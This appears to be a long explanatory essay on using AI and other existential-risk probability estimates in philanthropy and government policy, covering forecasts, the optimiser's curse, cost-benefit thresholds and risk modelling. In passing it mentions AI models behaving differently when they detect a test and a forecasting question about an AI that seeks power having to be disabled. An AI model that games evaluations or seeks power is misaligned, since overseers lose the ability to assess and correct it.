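| Danger | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 |
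|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |

Ord and the superforecasters both rank AI first, but they disagree about which of the other two risks is greater. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is about 33 times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war is about seven times theirs for engineered pandemics. If the two risks were equally tractable, a funder who followed Ord would fund biosecurity, and one who followed the superforecasters would fund nuclear security.

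The columns describe different events. Ord's existential catastrophes include permanent dystopia and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, so his figures should be higher than estimates of extinction alone. But this explains the reversal only if engineered pandemics are far more likely than nuclear wars to ruin humanity's future without killing everyone. That isn't obvious, since a nuclear war would also destroy cities and industry. The tournament's experts disagree with Ord more directly on nuclear war, where their median for extinction was 0.55%, over five times his figure for existential catastrophe.

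Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. His estimate for engineered pandemics is 33 times his estimate for nuclear war. Errors of a factor of three in opposite directions would change that ratio by a factor of nine, which isn't enough to reverse the order, but errors of a factor of ten could reverse it. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a researcher who posts as MichaelA considers a factor of three surprisingly confident for this subject. The superforecasters' median for engineered pandemics is about 330 times lower than Ord's figure, which suggests that MichaelA is right, though some of that gap comes from differences in definitions.

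The order also depends on how the list divides up the dangers. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord put natural pandemics at only 1 in 10,000, so a single entry for "pandemics" would hide a more than 300-fold difference between natural and engineered ones. His list also gives 1 in 30 to man-made dangers that nobody has foreseen and 1 in 50 to a mixed group that includes dystopias and nanotechnology, both far above his figure for nuclear war. MichaelA suggests that if these estimates are roughly right, donors should perhaps put more money into broad work such as improving how institutions make decisions. MichaelA also can't tell whether Ord's 10% for "unaligned" AI includes people misusing AI, which would call for different work, and points out that Ord's figures mainly describe scale, so even someone who accepted them all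 would not yet know where to donate.

### The optimiser's curse

AI ranks first in these lists, but there is a general reason to be suspicious of whatever ranks first in a list of uncertain estimates.

Suppose a foundation compares ten projects, each of which would save exactly 100 lives. Its estimates are unbiased, but their errors have a standard deviation of 30 lives. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 146. The foundation will choose that project expecting to save about 146 lives, but the project will save only 100. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

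The curse is much worse when estimates are wrong by factors of ten, as estimates of extinction risk may be. Suppose ten dangers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, and the standard deviation of the errors is a factor of ten. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.3%, thirty times too high.

Less certain estimates are also more likely to rank first. Suppose five of the ten dangers are well studied, with a typical error of only a factor of two, and the other five are speculative ones whose typical error is still a factor of ten. A speculative danger will rank first nearly nine times out of ten, even though all ten are equally dangerous.

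AI has the highest estimate on both lists and is among the hardest dangers to assess, so it might have come first even if it were no worse than the rest. It may still be the greatest danger, because the highest estimate usually belongs to the greatest danger if the true risks differ by more than the errors do. Nobody knows how much the true risks differ. A careful forecaster may also have started from a low probability and raised it only as far as she thought the evidence justified. Anyone who then lowered her estimate because it ranked highest would be counting the same doubt twice.

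Errors of this size happen even in better-studied fields. *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes an exchange with Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate to effective charities. Crouch had recommended a charity that treats children for parasitic worms, citing a published estimate that the treatment bought a year of healthy life for $3.40. To be cautious, he assumed that the charity wasted the 26% of its budget that went on other activities, but this raised the cost to only $4.60, still far lower than the same publication's estimates for mosquito nets. Later in 2011 GiveWell found mistakes in the calculation behind the published figure, and the true cost was about a hundred times higher.

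### Karnofsky's correction

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argued in that 2011 essay that donors should combine an estimate with a prior, meaning what they would have expected before seeing the estimate. He compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. The website BeerAdvocate in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average, 3.66. The same formula would give the new restaurant 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

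For charities, Karnofsky used a formula that he had asked Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, to work out. It assumes that the value of possible projects follows a bell curve with an average of zero, and it measures value in standard deviations of that curve. If the estimate is $X$ and its error has a standard deviation of $e$, the corrected value is

$$\frac{X}{1+e^2}.$$

| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Corrected value |
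|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

When the error in an estimate is as large as the estimate itself, a bigger promise is worth less than a smaller one, so Bostrom's mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. Karnofsky also had in mind people who said that preventing extinction must be the best cause because "any imaginable probability of success" would give it the highest expected value.

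The weak point is the assumption that project values follow a bell curve. The curve's tails are so thin that a project 10 standard deviations above average is about $5\times10^{21}$ times rarer than an average one, which practically rules out extraordinary projects before anyone has looked at the evidence. Yet some projects have been extraordinary, such as the eradication of smallpox.

Karnofsky's formula gave 0.001, but a different prior gives a very different answer. Suppose that one project in 1,000 is worth 1,000 units and the rest are worth one. An evaluator recognises 90% of the extraordinary projects but also calls 5% of the ordinary ones extraordinary. When she calls a project extraordinary, there is only a 1.8% chance that she is right, and the project's expected value is about 19 units. That is far below an estimate of 1,000, but still about 19 times the value of an ordinary project.

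A prior can also assign too much probability to extraordinary projects. If projects worth ten times as much are less than ten times as rare at every scale, enormous promises dominate again. The correction therefore depends on how common extraordinary projects are, and funders have hardly any data on this for work to prevent extinction.

Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) notes that Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy both recommended Bayesian corrections. The "wrong way reductions" in its title are solutions that replace a problem with a harder one, and the complaint is fair if a funder knows no more about the prior than about the project. Karnofsky partly agrees. He wrote that people can rarely make the correction by formal calculation, and he recalled that BeerAdvocate's rankings changed dramatically when the site changed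 its number of extra reviews. He trusted his intuitions more than his model. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* recommends correcting informally by giving an expected value less weight when the reasoning behind it is shakier.

For AI, this advice applies to the whole calculation as well as to the probability of catastrophe. A funder could accept an estimate of 3% risk and still doubt that a particular grant would remove a thousandth of that risk.

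### Paying to find out

A funder can also spend money on reducing the uncertainty. Suppose the figure of 1 in 10,000 for danger A is an average of two possibilities: a 5% chance that $100 million of research would remove 1/1,000 of the risk, and a 95% chance that it would remove only about 1/19,000. A pilot study could show which is true. If it showed the larger effect, the funder would switch from B to A and save 240,000 lives instead of 80,000. This possibility raises the expected number of lives saved from 80,000 to 88,000, so it is worth spending up to about $9 million of the $100 million on the study.

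By contrast, a study that could at most raise the estimated probability of A from 3% to 4% would be worth nothing to this funder, because B would still be the better choice.

Forecasts can help identify the evidence worth looking for. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched for events that would change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters, and turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria. Eight skilled forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

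A question's value of information depends on how likely each answer is and how much each would change the forecaster's estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%. One event would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so finding out whether it happens would change her estimate by about 0.1 percentage points on average. Another event has a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate would rise to 3% if it happened and fall to 0.5% if it didn't, an average change of 0.8 points, so the second event is the better one to ask about.

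McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much it could reveal, as a percentage of the most that any question could. They compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

| Event | Where the question came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people in a country of money, votes or movement by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
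| Growth in revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable or destroy an AI that seeks power, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Researchers succeed in aligning superintelligence | Platform | 0.28% |
| Human-machine intelligence parity | Platform | 0.14% |

Nine of the 13 questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The parity question's low score fits Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that such a milestone gives policymakers little information.

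The comparison questions were fairly easy to beat, because people choose popular questions that interest them and the platforms weren't trying to find informative ones. The eight forecasters were also a very small group and had to make difficult conditional estimates quickly. The method was expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

Even the highest-scoring question would give the forecasters only about 6% of what they could possibly learn. The two highest-scoring events are themselves disasters, so a funder can prepare to notice them but can't pay to get the answer early. It can pay for tests of whether AI systems seek power. The experts, who put the chance of extinction at 17% on average, were more interested than the superforecasters in evidence about alignment, so the choice of tests depends partly on whose estimate the funder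 relies on.

### How funders limit the numbers

In 2011 GiveWell preferred donations with strong evidence of doing a lot of good over donations with weak evidence of doing far more. It has since built a version of Karnofsky's correction into some of its calculations. For example, it divides its estimate for deworming by about eight because the estimate relies heavily on a single trial.

People who fund work against extinction have no trials to draw on. If they cut the estimated value of every such grant by the same factor, they would change how money is divided between extinction and other causes, but not how those grants rank against each other. To change the ranking, they would have to decide how much less reliable their AI estimates are than, say, their asteroid estimates.

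Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has paid for many of the forecasts in this field. It funded the conditional trees study and the 2023 collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters. Beard and colleagues report that it also commissioned superforecasters to estimate the chance of a nuclear war. But it has not given all its money to the cause with the highest expected value.

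In 2016 Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, called its approach "worldview diversification". A worldview is a set of beliefs about what matters and which evidence to trust. One might count future generations as heavily as people alive today, while another might put more weight on proven ways of helping people now. The organisation divides its money among the worldviews it finds plausible and looks for the best grants within each.

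Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that future people matter as much as people alive today, and that if they do, a grant to reduce extinction risk does a million times as much good as a health grant. A funder who divides the budget in proportion to these probabilities would spend 10% on reducing extinction risk. A funder who maximizes expected value would spend the whole budget on it, even if the chance were 1%.

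Dividing the budget limits the damage from a bad estimate, since a mistaken p(doom) can misdirect only the part that relies on it. But if the estimate is right, the funder loses a great deal by spending the rest elsewhere. Setting the shares also requires a judgement about how much future people count, which forecasts can't provide. Within the share for preventing extinction, the funder still has to choose between pandemics and nuclear war, which Ord and the superforecasters rank in opposite order.

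## How do the numbers enter laws, budgets and safety rules?

A foundation can divide its budget as it likes, but a government agency usually has to show that an expensive rule is worth the money. American agencies do this with cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and estimate it by asking people what they would pay or by comparing the wages of safe and dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

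Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply these official values to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They list measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume these would lower the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. Five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's chance of dying would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at the lowest official value. Discounting this for ten years at 7% a year, the highest official rate, leaves $646 billion, which is more than the measures would cost, even without counting benefits to anyone abroad.

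Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't justify spending to prevent catastrophes by counting all the people who might live in the future, because that argument would also justify extreme sacrifices that voters would reject. Their own case for the spending barely depends on future people, since Americans already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life saved.

The weak point is the assumption that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but they have no data or model for it. They use published risk estimates only to make the figure look plausible. They take Toby Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered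 pandemics, and add his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, which they assume would kill five billion people, mostly through famine. Together these imply a risk of 1.85% per decade, so the measures would have to remove about 5% of it. If the true risk were 0.1% per decade, the measures would have to remove 62% of it to cover their cost.

About $300 billion of the costs they itemise would go on biological threats and only $10 billion on AI, although Ord's estimate for AI is the highest of the three. The argument for the biological spending is also much better, partly because it draws on history. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a 1% chance each year. The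 measures would have to prevent one in five of them to achieve that reduction, and whether they would is still a guess.

### How much to spend on AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the same official values to AI alone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of average American output. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, then asks how much of the risk the money would remove. He assumes that a country spends a share $s$ of its output each year for ten years, after which AI either causes extinction or doesn't. The chance of extinction is

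$$\delta=\delta_0\left[(1-\varphi)+\varphi e^{-ks}\right],$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, $\varphi$ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and $k$ measures how well the spending works. His baseline is a 1% risk, half of it removable. He sets $k$ so that spending one full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how this changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

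| Assumption | Best share of output to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as a second population of today's size | 29.5% |

The value Jones places on a life has some support in what people pay for safety, although nobody has observed them paying to avoid extinction. His estimate of the risk comes from opinion, for which he cites the AI Impacts surveys. No survey supports his figures for how much spending can reduce the risk or how quickly.

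All the shares in the table are large, but the best share to spend falls quite abruptly as the risk declines. With Jones's other baseline values, it is zero when the risk is below about 0.24% over the decade. The 2022 tournament's medians for extinction by AI, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, come to about 0.05% and 0.38% per decade if spread evenly to 2100. In the model, the best amount to spend is nothing at the superforecasters' estimate and about 5% of output a year at the specialists'. This comparison is rough because the forecasters presumably expected people to take some precautions, while Jones's starting risk assumes none.

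Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The average best share was 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but in a third it was zero. The 65% depends on the range he chose for the risk, which he drew evenly from 0% to 2%, so only one run in forty had a risk as low as the superforecasters imply. He doesn't claim to know the right amount, only that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

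Governments don't spend this much even on extinction risks that they understand better. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) estimates that about $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defence lowered each American's chance of dying in an impact over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That would save about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones. Governments may spend so little partly because deflecting an asteroid also protects countries that didn't pay. The same is true of AI safety research, and if one country restrains its AI companies, others may be tempted to speed up. Chevalier also doubts that voters can judge whether their government spends enough on a danger whose probability is a matter of opinion.

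Her figure is rough because it assumes the programme halved the risk. But if it is even approximately right, it shows that a government might not spend in line with its own valuations, even when the probability is well supported.

### Working backwards from the cost

An official who trusts none of these estimates can still work out a measure's break-even probability, as in the earlier example of compulsory safety tests. If the measure costs $C$ and removes a share $r$ of a risk that would cause a loss $L$, this is

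$$p^*=\frac{C}{rL}.$$

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, about a year of world output, and a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the measure costs $10 billion, it is worth adopting when the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.1%. If it costs $1 trillion, the chance has to be above 10%. The table compares these thresholds with median estimates of the chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100.

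| Who gave the estimate | Median | Is a $10 billion measure worth it? | Is a $1 trillion measure worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% | Yes | No |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 12% | Yes | Yes |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 2% | Yes | No |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 10% | Yes | Exactly at the threshold |

The groups again agree about the cheap measure and disagree about the expensive one. The probability used to judge a measure has to cover the same period as the measure. Even the cheap measure is not justified if it works for only a few years, because the panel's median probability for 2030 with slow progress was 0.08%.

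The answer depends just as much on the value placed on the loss. At $10 million a life, $100 trillion is the value of only ten million lives. The lives of 340 million Americans would be worth $3,400 trillion, and against extinction the $1 trillion measure would then break even at a probability of about 0.3%. That is below even the superforecasters' 0.38%, so two officials who agree on the probability can still disagree about the measure if they value the loss differently. Chevalier points out that valuing extinction as the sum of individual deaths is an assumption, and that people may not be willing to pay on that scale.

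The formula also leaves out time. If the catastrophe were 30 years away, discounting at 3% a year would raise the threshold for the $10 billion measure from 0.1% to 0.24%, and discounting at 7% would raise it to 0.76%. Side effects can matter more. If the measure also added 0.05 percentage points to the chance of some other $100 trillion disaster, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies, it would add $50 billion in expected costs and raise the threshold from 0.1% to 0.6%.

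The official may also be unsure about $r$. If the measure is equally likely to remove a tenth of the risk or none of it, the official can use the average, 5%, and the threshold doubles. But using the average overstates the benefit when a measure works worst in the situations where the danger is greatest. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. In one, AI is fairly easy to control, the risk is 1% and safety tests remove 19% of it. In the other, AI is very hard to control, the risk is 19% and the tests remove 1% of it. The tests lower the risk by 0.19 percentage points in either case. An official who multiplied the average risk, 10%, by the average share removed, also 10%, would get a full percentage point. That would overstate the benefit fivefold, and the official would approve a $1 trillion measure that was worth $190 billion.

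### The national risk register

Governments also rank dangers without working out what each would cost. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which came out in July, is the public version of a more detailed security assessment. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score 87 separate risks, from flooding to attacks on satellites, and eight linked scenarios. For each risk, they describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after leaving out highly unlikely extremes. They then put its likelihood in one of five bands:

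| Score | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, but the likelihood of attacks over only two, because attackers' intentions and abilities change faster. They also score the impact from 1 to 5. According to an earlier edition of the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology*, they rate several kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and combine the ratings into one score. Experts from industry, universities and charities then challenge the results.

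A pandemic from an unknown pathogen has the top impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. Officials can defend a range this wide more easily than an exact figure, and it is precise enough to show that a pandemic deserves more preparation than most other entries.

The bands are much less useful for extinction. The tournament's two medians for extinction by AI, spread evenly over the century, come to about 0.02% and 0.19% over five years. Both fall in the lowest band, along with a risk of one in a billion. The top impact score has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed a million people would score the same as one that killed everyone. Officials would probably leave extinction out anyway, because they exclude extremes.

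The government assesses AI separately from the main list, as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Officials must still consider how AI could worsen the risks on the main list, such as cyberattacks. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) object that this approach leaves out sudden AI emergencies. They report that the underlying security assessment excludes risks with an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000 and emerging risks more than two years away.

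They also describe a case in which the ranking was right but the preparation failed. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but planners hadn't prepared for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues would rather plan without likelihoods. The government partly agrees, since it keeps stockpiles and response teams for consequences common to many disasters.

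### What reactors taught regulators

Some safety rules contain a probability. The US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours (over 114,000 years), so engineers test the parts and calculate how often several would fail together.

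Nuclear engineers developed this into a general method. Its first large-scale application was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The study used event trees, which start with a fault such as a burst pipe and trace what happens depending on whether each safety system works. It also used fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

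Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, and each of two emergency pumps fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core loses its cooling once in ten million years. But if one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a flooded room, both fail about one time in 1,000. The accident is then about ten times more likely, although each pump is as reliable as before.

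The study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Its summary, which reached far more readers than the technical volumes, compared the danger of a reactor accident to that of a meteor strike. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979 and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

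The Commission stopped relying on the 1975 study's overall risk estimate but kept its fault and event trees, and it still uses such models to find the weak points in a plant. The study had shown that small leaks and operators' mistakes mattered more than engineers had thought, and both later contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. An analysis can therefore show which repairs to fund even if nobody trusts its overall estimate.

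### Applying the method to AI

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to model how their most advanced systems could cause large-scale harm, and to estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. The code requires "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no consensus on what they are. The code also accepts a verbal score such as "moderate" instead of a percentage. California's law on advanced AI defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from one event, but it doesn't set a limit on the acceptable probability of such an event.

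The most detailed proposal for producing such estimates is Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They divide a danger into scenarios, each with a kind of attacker, a target and a method. For cyberattacks, the expected yearly damage is

$$\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times\text{chance of success}\times\text{damage per success}.$$

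They first estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how much each factor would change if a model reached a given score on a test of hacking skill. For example, if 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 150, the attempts per group to eight and the success rate to 4%, the expected damage rises to $48 million a year, nearly five times as much, although no single factor more than doubled.

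The experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor. A computer then repeatedly draws a random value from each range and multiplies the values together, which produces a spread of possible damage. Murray and colleagues want this method to support claims such as "if a model scores above X, we can be 90% confident that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion". Regulators could compare such a claim with a legal limit. But the 90% would measure the experts' confidence in their own inputs, and Roger Cooke's studies found that most experts' ranges are too narrow.

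Few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack well, so Murray and colleagues also use language models as simulated experts, after comparing the models' answers with people's. Hundreds of estimates can then be updated with little effort whenever a new AI system comes out. But the models could also repeat the same mistake across hundreds of estimates, since they are trained on what people have already written.

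*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which Murray co-wrote with other researchers after a workshop of 22 experts, lists several further difficulties:

- Tests of skill show what a system can do, but not how often people will use it to do harm. Models also reach the top scores quickly, and may behave differently when they detect a test.
- Records of cyberattacks rarely show whether AI helped. As more attackers use it, researchers will also lose the AI-free baseline that they need for comparison.
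- Most current models treat the factors as independent. Five factors have ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors have 45, so estimating every relationship soon becomes impractical.
- AI systems can fail in ways that nobody listed in advance, whereas reactor engineers know most of the parts that can break.

Assuming that the steps of an attack are independent can change the estimate as much as it did for the pumps. Suppose an attack has two steps and 10% of attackers succeed at each. If attackers who succeed at the first step are no more likely than others to succeed at the second, 1% succeed at both, but if the same 10% succeed at each step, the figure is 10%. AI makes this problem worse because a model that helps with one step will probably help with the next.

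Others have tried to reduce these problems. One option is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which. But a yes-or-no factor that depends on ten others needs 1,024 separate probabilities, and a standard network can't represent feedback, such as defenders improving after an attack. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from a system's abilities, knowledge and access, trace how each could lead to harm, and put the likelihood in wide bands instead of calculating an exact probability. This is a more thorough search for dangers, though Murray and colleagues warn that it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

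These models are more convincing for cybercrime than for extinction. Companies suffer cyberattacks every day, so if a model predicts that losses will grow tenfold and they don't, its makers know that something is wrong. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control over AI as well, but they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks.

### Asking about the safeguard too

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided some of this uncertainty by asking directly how much safeguards would reduce a risk. In a study published in July 2025, it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.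 It fell back to 0.4% if governments also required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers, and if AI companies kept their models closed and protected them against misuse.

In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues also asked for estimates with and without precautions, but they described the precautions only in general terms, so a legislator can't tell from the results which law would help. The biological study names specific safeguards. Lowering the risk from 1.5% to 0.4% would prevent at least 1,100 deaths a year on average. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, the safeguards would be worth adopting if they cost less than $11 billion a year. That limit would be higher if such epidemics usually killed more than 100,000 people.

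Most of the experts expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. Tests with the non-profit SecureBio suggested that a model released in April 2025 had already reached it. The experts had misjudged the timing badly, but their estimate of 1.5% was conditional on AI reaching that level, whenever that happened, so a legislator could use it as soon as a model passed the test.

The 0.4% estimate is still a judgement, and experts who were wrong about how fast AI would improve may also be wrong about how well the safeguards would work. But a government can check part of that judgement without waiting for an epidemic, by sending DNA companies disguised orders for dangerous sequences and counting how many they fill.

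## Would a range or a grade of confidence serve better than a single number?

An official can use a break-even probability only if she knows whether the risk is above or below it. When experts' estimates fall on both sides, she can average them into one number or try to decide using the whole range. The usual argument for keeping the range starts with the example of an urn.

### Unknown odds

Daniel Ellsberg asked people to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The urn held 30 red balls and 60 that were black or yellow, but the people betting were not told the proportion of black to yellow. A correct bet won $100. They chose first between red and black, and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Most people chose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second.

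No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers red to black must think red is more likely, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is more likely, because yellow wins under either bet. Both popular bets have known odds. Red has a one-third chance and "black or yellow" has a two-thirds chance, whereas the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds.

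These choices break one of the axioms behind Savage's theorem, but Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that they are deliberate and orderly. He tried the bets on leading decision theorists, and several, including Savage, kept to their choices after thinking about the conflict with the axiom. Ellsberg thought that such people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, though they don't expect the worst.

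Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports another explanation. A stranger who offers you a bet may know something you don't, so people learn to avoid unknown odds and carry the habit over to a fair urn. If that is right, people are misapplying a sensible habit, and their choices give no reason to abandon single probabilities. Some later experiments also found the pattern less common than researchers had assumed.

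### Belief as a committee

People who take Ellsberg's choices at face value often represent a belief as an imprecise probability, which is a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. For the urn, every assignment in the set gives red a probability of one third, but the probability of black varies across the set from zero to two thirds. Each assignment gives every option an expected value, so an option has a range of expected values. When evidence arrives, each assignment is revised by Bayes' rule.

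The main reason to give a range instead of a single number is that the evidence can be too thin to support an exact figure. Suppose a stranger pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste. Putting the chance that the next thing will be toothpaste at 54% seems as arbitrary as putting it at 18%, and giving a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest.

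But a range can be too wide to be useful. Suppose an official puts the risk of an AI catastrophe between 0.1% and 10%, and then sees evidence that is ten times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Her range moves to between 1% and 53%. If she had claimed to know nothing and started with 0% to 100%, her range would not have moved, because it includes probabilities so close to zero that they stay near zero after any such evidence. She could therefore never learn from it. To avoid this, she has to exclude some probabilities as unreasonable, which takes judgement, just as choosing a single number does.

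### Choosing with a range

Suppose the catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage and a measure costing $1 billion would certainly prevent it. The measure's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the risk is above 1%. With the official's range of 0.1% to 10%, the expected loss from doing nothing is between $100 million and $10 billion. Adopting the measure costs $1 billion whatever the risk.

One rule is to compare the options by their worst expected value anywhere in the range. Here the worst expected loss is $10 billion if she does nothing and $1 billion if she adopts the measure, so she adopts it. The same rule matches the choices most people make in Ellsberg's experiment. But in this example only the top of the range matters. If it were 0.9%, she would do nothing, and if it were 50%, she would pay up to $50 billion.

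The ends of the range depend on whose estimates she includes. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI specialists' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report gave an estimate above 77%. Under the worst-case rule, including that estimate would multiply the amount a government should pay by more than six. The rule also doesn't always favour precaution. If the measure itself had a chance of between zero and 10% of causing an equally bad disaster, its worst expected loss would be $11 billion and she would reject it.

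The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted mix of the worst and best cases. In this example, the official adopts the measure if she gives the worst case more than about 9% of the weight. Ellsberg instead mixed the worst case with the person's best estimate. If the official's best estimate is 0.5% and she gives that estimate nine-tenths of the weight, she acts as if the risk were 1.45% and adopts the measure. For a single choice like this, using either mix amounts to picking one probability from the range. But she can defend the weight openly as a policy on caution, without claiming to believe the risk is 1.45%.

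A third rule excludes an option only if every committee member prefers the same alternative to it. Members who put the risk above 1% prefer the measure and those who put it below 1% prefer doing nothing, so the rule excludes neither. The table compares the three rules.

| Range for the risk | Worst case | Equal weight on worst and best | Exclude only what every member thinks inferior |
|---|---|---|---|
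| 0.1% to 0.9% | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 0.1% to 1.5% | Adopt | Do nothing | Either |
| 0.1% to 10% | Adopt | Adopt | Either |
| 2% to 10% | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |

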